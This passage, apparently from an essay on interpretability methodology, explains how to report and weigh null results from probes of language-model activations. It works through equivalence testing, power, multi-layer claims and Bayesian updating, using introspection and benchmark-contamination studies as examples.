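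The null result doesn't support the claim that the model ignores the rejected branch. The probe used a layer that worked well for the chosen branch, and another layer might work better for the rejected one. When the lines that differed came before the names of the states, the probe's accuracy for the rejected branch was 0.703, compared with 0.517 for the strongest control that Sion ran afterwards. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests the result depends on where in the prompt the model can combine the information.

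Sion considered a follow-up with about 600 new families and decided against it. If the true advantage over chance were about 0.02, the test would have had power of only about 0.35. It would probably have produced a second null result whether or not the effect was real.

### Showing that an effect is small

A p-value of 0.18 isn't evidence that an effect is zero. An equivalence test addresses that claim more directly. The researcher sets the smallest effect that would matter, such as an AUROC of 0.60, and tests whether the data exclude effects at least that large. To show equivalence at the 5 percent level, the 90 percent confidence interval must lie entirely between 0.40 and 0.60. The lower limit covers probes that rank the examples backwards.

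Suppose two studies both report an AUROC of 0.52. With 100 test examples per class, the confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.59, which excludes 0.60. With only 20 per class, it widens to about 0.37 to 0.67, so 0.60 remains plausible. Both scores are "not significantly different from chance", so reporting only that would hide the difference.

Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the scores, based on the purpose of the probe. For a monitoring tool, it could be the lowest AUROC that would make the tool useful. Claiming that a layer contains almost no signal requires a narrow margin and therefore a lot of data. If the true AUROC is 0.50, about 180 test examples per class give a 90 percent chance of excluding effects of 0.10 or more. Excluding effects of 0.02 or more with the same probability takes about 4,500 per class.

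Sion didn't set a margin for the rejected branch. The published interval suggests that the 90 percent interval would have an upper limit of about 0.55, so the result excludes an accuracy of 0.60 but not quite one of 0.55.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) used an equivalence test to study whether language models notice changes to their own activations. The null result concerns the models' answers, not a probe. Ferrara altered part of a model's computation, asked the model whether anything had changed, and compared its answers with those from sham trials, where nothing was altered. Over 11,216 pairs of trials with two models, the answers had an AUROC of 0.5007. Ferrara calculated the smallest equivalence margin the data could support instead of choosing one, and put the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points.

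Two controls make this null result informative. Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to report such changes, then tested it on 100 interventions using directions that were not in its training data and on 100 sham trials. It answered all 200 correctly, so the test can detect the ability when a model has it. Linear probes on the altered layer also distinguished interventions from sham trials, with accuracies of 95.8 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 75.0 percent in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, so both models' activations contained information that their answers did not convey.

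The bound of 0.15 percentage points accounts only for sampling error, so it understates the uncertainty. Ferrara dropped trials in which a model gave no usable answer. Counting those trials as "no change" would have reversed the sign of the estimated effect and made it about thirty times as large. The effect would still be small, but this one scoring decision changes the estimate far more than sampling error does.

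The conclusion also applies only to the yes-or-no answer. In one set of trials, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always answered that nothing had changed, so its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Its stated confidence still separated interventions from sham trials, with an AUROC of 0.647.

An equivalence test isn't enough on its own, because a broken probe can pass it. If training fails so badly that a probe gives every example the same score, its AUROC is exactly 0.5 and resampling the test examples produces an interval of zero width, so the probe passes with any margin. Only a positive control or a planted signal would reveal the problem.

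### Claims about one layer and claims about all layers

A layer sweep can support a claim that some layer carries a signal or a claim that no tested layer does, but the two claims need different tests. A researcher who claims that "truth is readable at some layer" of a 40-layer model has to correct for testing 40 layers, for instance with the permutation test on the highest score.

To claim that truth is not readable with an AUROC above 0.60 at any tested layer, a researcher needs all 40 layers to pass the equivalence test. Each test can use the 5 percent level without a correction for multiple comparisons. If the claim is false, at least one layer has a true AUROC above 0.60, and the researcher could make the claim only if that layer passed by mistake. This happens at most 5 percent of the time, however many layers are tested.

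Requiring all 40 layers to pass takes a larger sample. Suppose no layer carries any signal and the layers' scores are independent. With 100 test examples per class, each layer has a 58 percent chance of passing, and the chance that all 40 pass is practically zero. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes about 360 examples per class, twice as many as a single layer needs for a 90 percent chance of passing. Neighboring layers have correlated scores, so the actual requirement is probably somewhat lower.

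Many sweeps will pass neither a significance test nor an equivalence test. If the best layer scores 0.58 with an interval from 0.50 to 0.66, the sweep neither shows a signal nor rules out a useful one. "Not significant at any layer" describes this outcome correctly, but readers may take it to mean that every layer passed an equivalence test.

### When a probe misses a known exposure

A null result on a case with a known answer is evidence about the probe. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data included the test questions. Braun trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish suspect questions from similar ones the model hadn't seen. The probes read the activations before the answer, since otherwise they might detect only that the model can answer the question.

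Two sets of questions usually differ in wording too, and a probe can use those differences. To correct for this, Braun looks at how accuracy changes with depth:

$$T=\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell-B_\ell),\qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell=0.$$

$A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, and $B_\ell$ is the accuracy of a probe that separates two groups of unseen questions with a similar difference in wording. A permutation test shows how large $T$ could be by chance. In simulations, the method had 80 percent power when accuracy rose by one to two percentage points from the embedding to the best layer.

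Braun then applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. The result was null at both repetition counts tested. Part of the reason is that the baseline $B_\ell$ is an estimate. When Braun recalculated it with different random splits, its contribution to $T$ varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the permutation test's null distribution. Combining the two sources of variation makes the null distribution 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide, which raised the p-value of the study's one nominally significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

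The simulations hadn't revealed this problem because they split the questions by the variable that caused the differences in wording. For real text, Braun had only a rough substitute for that variable. Planted signals can be misleading in the same way if the rest of the simulated data is tidier than real activations.

The null result may mean that the models hadn't memorized the questions they had seen, or that they had but the trace was too small to detect. According to Braun, an earlier probe by Liu and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.54 on such models for questions that appeared once in training, and 0.52 for questions that appeared twice. The method also can't detect a trace that raises accuracy equally at every layer, whatever the sample size, because the weights $w_\ell$ add up to zero and the effect cancels out.

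Braun rightly leaves open whether models carry a readable sign of familiarity. The experiment works like a failed positive control. If the method finds nothing in models known to have been trained on the questions, a null result on another model is no evidence that it wasn't trained on them to a similar extent.

Braun proposes training models on 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 copies of each question and finding the smallest number that the method detects with 80 percent power. A null result on a related model would then be evidence against exposure to more copies than that, although the calibration might not carry over to another model.

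### When repeated failure is evidence of absence

A null result from a sensitive, well-powered test must be able to count against a specific hypothesis, as Sion also argues. Someone can always imagine an encoding that no probe has tested for, and if that were a sufficient reply, no experiment could count against the claim that a model represents something. A later finding can overturn the evidence from a null result, but this is true of most scientific evidence.

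Bayes' rule shows how much a null result should count. The odds that a readable signal is present change by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{null}\mid\text{present})}{P(\text{null}\mid\text{absent})}.$$

Suppose a researcher starts with a 50 percent probability that a signal is present. A probe with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-positive rate gives a null result 20 percent of the time when the signal is present and 95 percent of the time when it is absent. The ratio of these rates is 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, so a null result lowers the probability of a signal to 17 percent. For the probe from the earlier example, with 15 percent power, the ratio is 0.85/0.95, and the probability falls only to 47 percent.

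Three null results from independent probes with 80 percent power would reduce the probability to about 1 percent. In practice the probes are rarely independent, because one obstacle can defeat all of them. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the signal, if present, has a form that none of the three can read. The probability of three null results given a signal is then

$$0.3\times0.95^3+0.7\times0.2^3\approx0.263,$$

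compared with $0.95^3\approx0.857$ without one.

| Evidence | Probability of a signal, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| One null result, 15% power | 47% |
| One null result, 80% power | 17% |
| Three null results, 80% power, independent | 1% |
| Three null results, 80% power, 30% chance of a shared blind spot | 23% |
| Three null results, 80% power, 5% chance of a shared blind spot | 6% |

With a 30 percent chance of a shared blind spot, even a hundred more null results of the same kind would leave the probability that the information is present at about 23 percent. Reducing the chance of a blind spot would lower that probability much more. A researcher can do this by varying the probe family, token position, label coding and prompt wording, and confirming each time that the procedure can detect a known signal. Shared blind spots do occur in practice: in the minimal-pair experiments, ordinary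 probes repeatedly missed a copied digit that was present.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. If a model answers questions about a property correctly, the researcher might start out 99 percent sure that the model encodes it. The same three null results, with a 5 percent chance of a shared blind spot, would lower that to 85 percent. A better conclusion than absence is that the probes were applied in the wrong place or tested for the wrong kind of code. Repeated null results are most persuasive when the model's behavior gives no sign of the property either.

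A careful report of a null result names the model, the read points, the probe and the sample, then gives the size of effect that the data exclude and the evidence that the procedure could have found it. For a hypothetical study of a 32-layer model, it could read:

> We trained linear probes on 4,000 statements at the final token of each of the 32 layers, and none predicted truth above chance. The 90 percent confidence interval for AUROC lay between 0.40 and 0.60 at every layer. The same procedure detected 19 of 20 planted signals with an AUROC of 0.60. We did not test other token positions or nonlinear codes, and we cannot exclude weaker signals.
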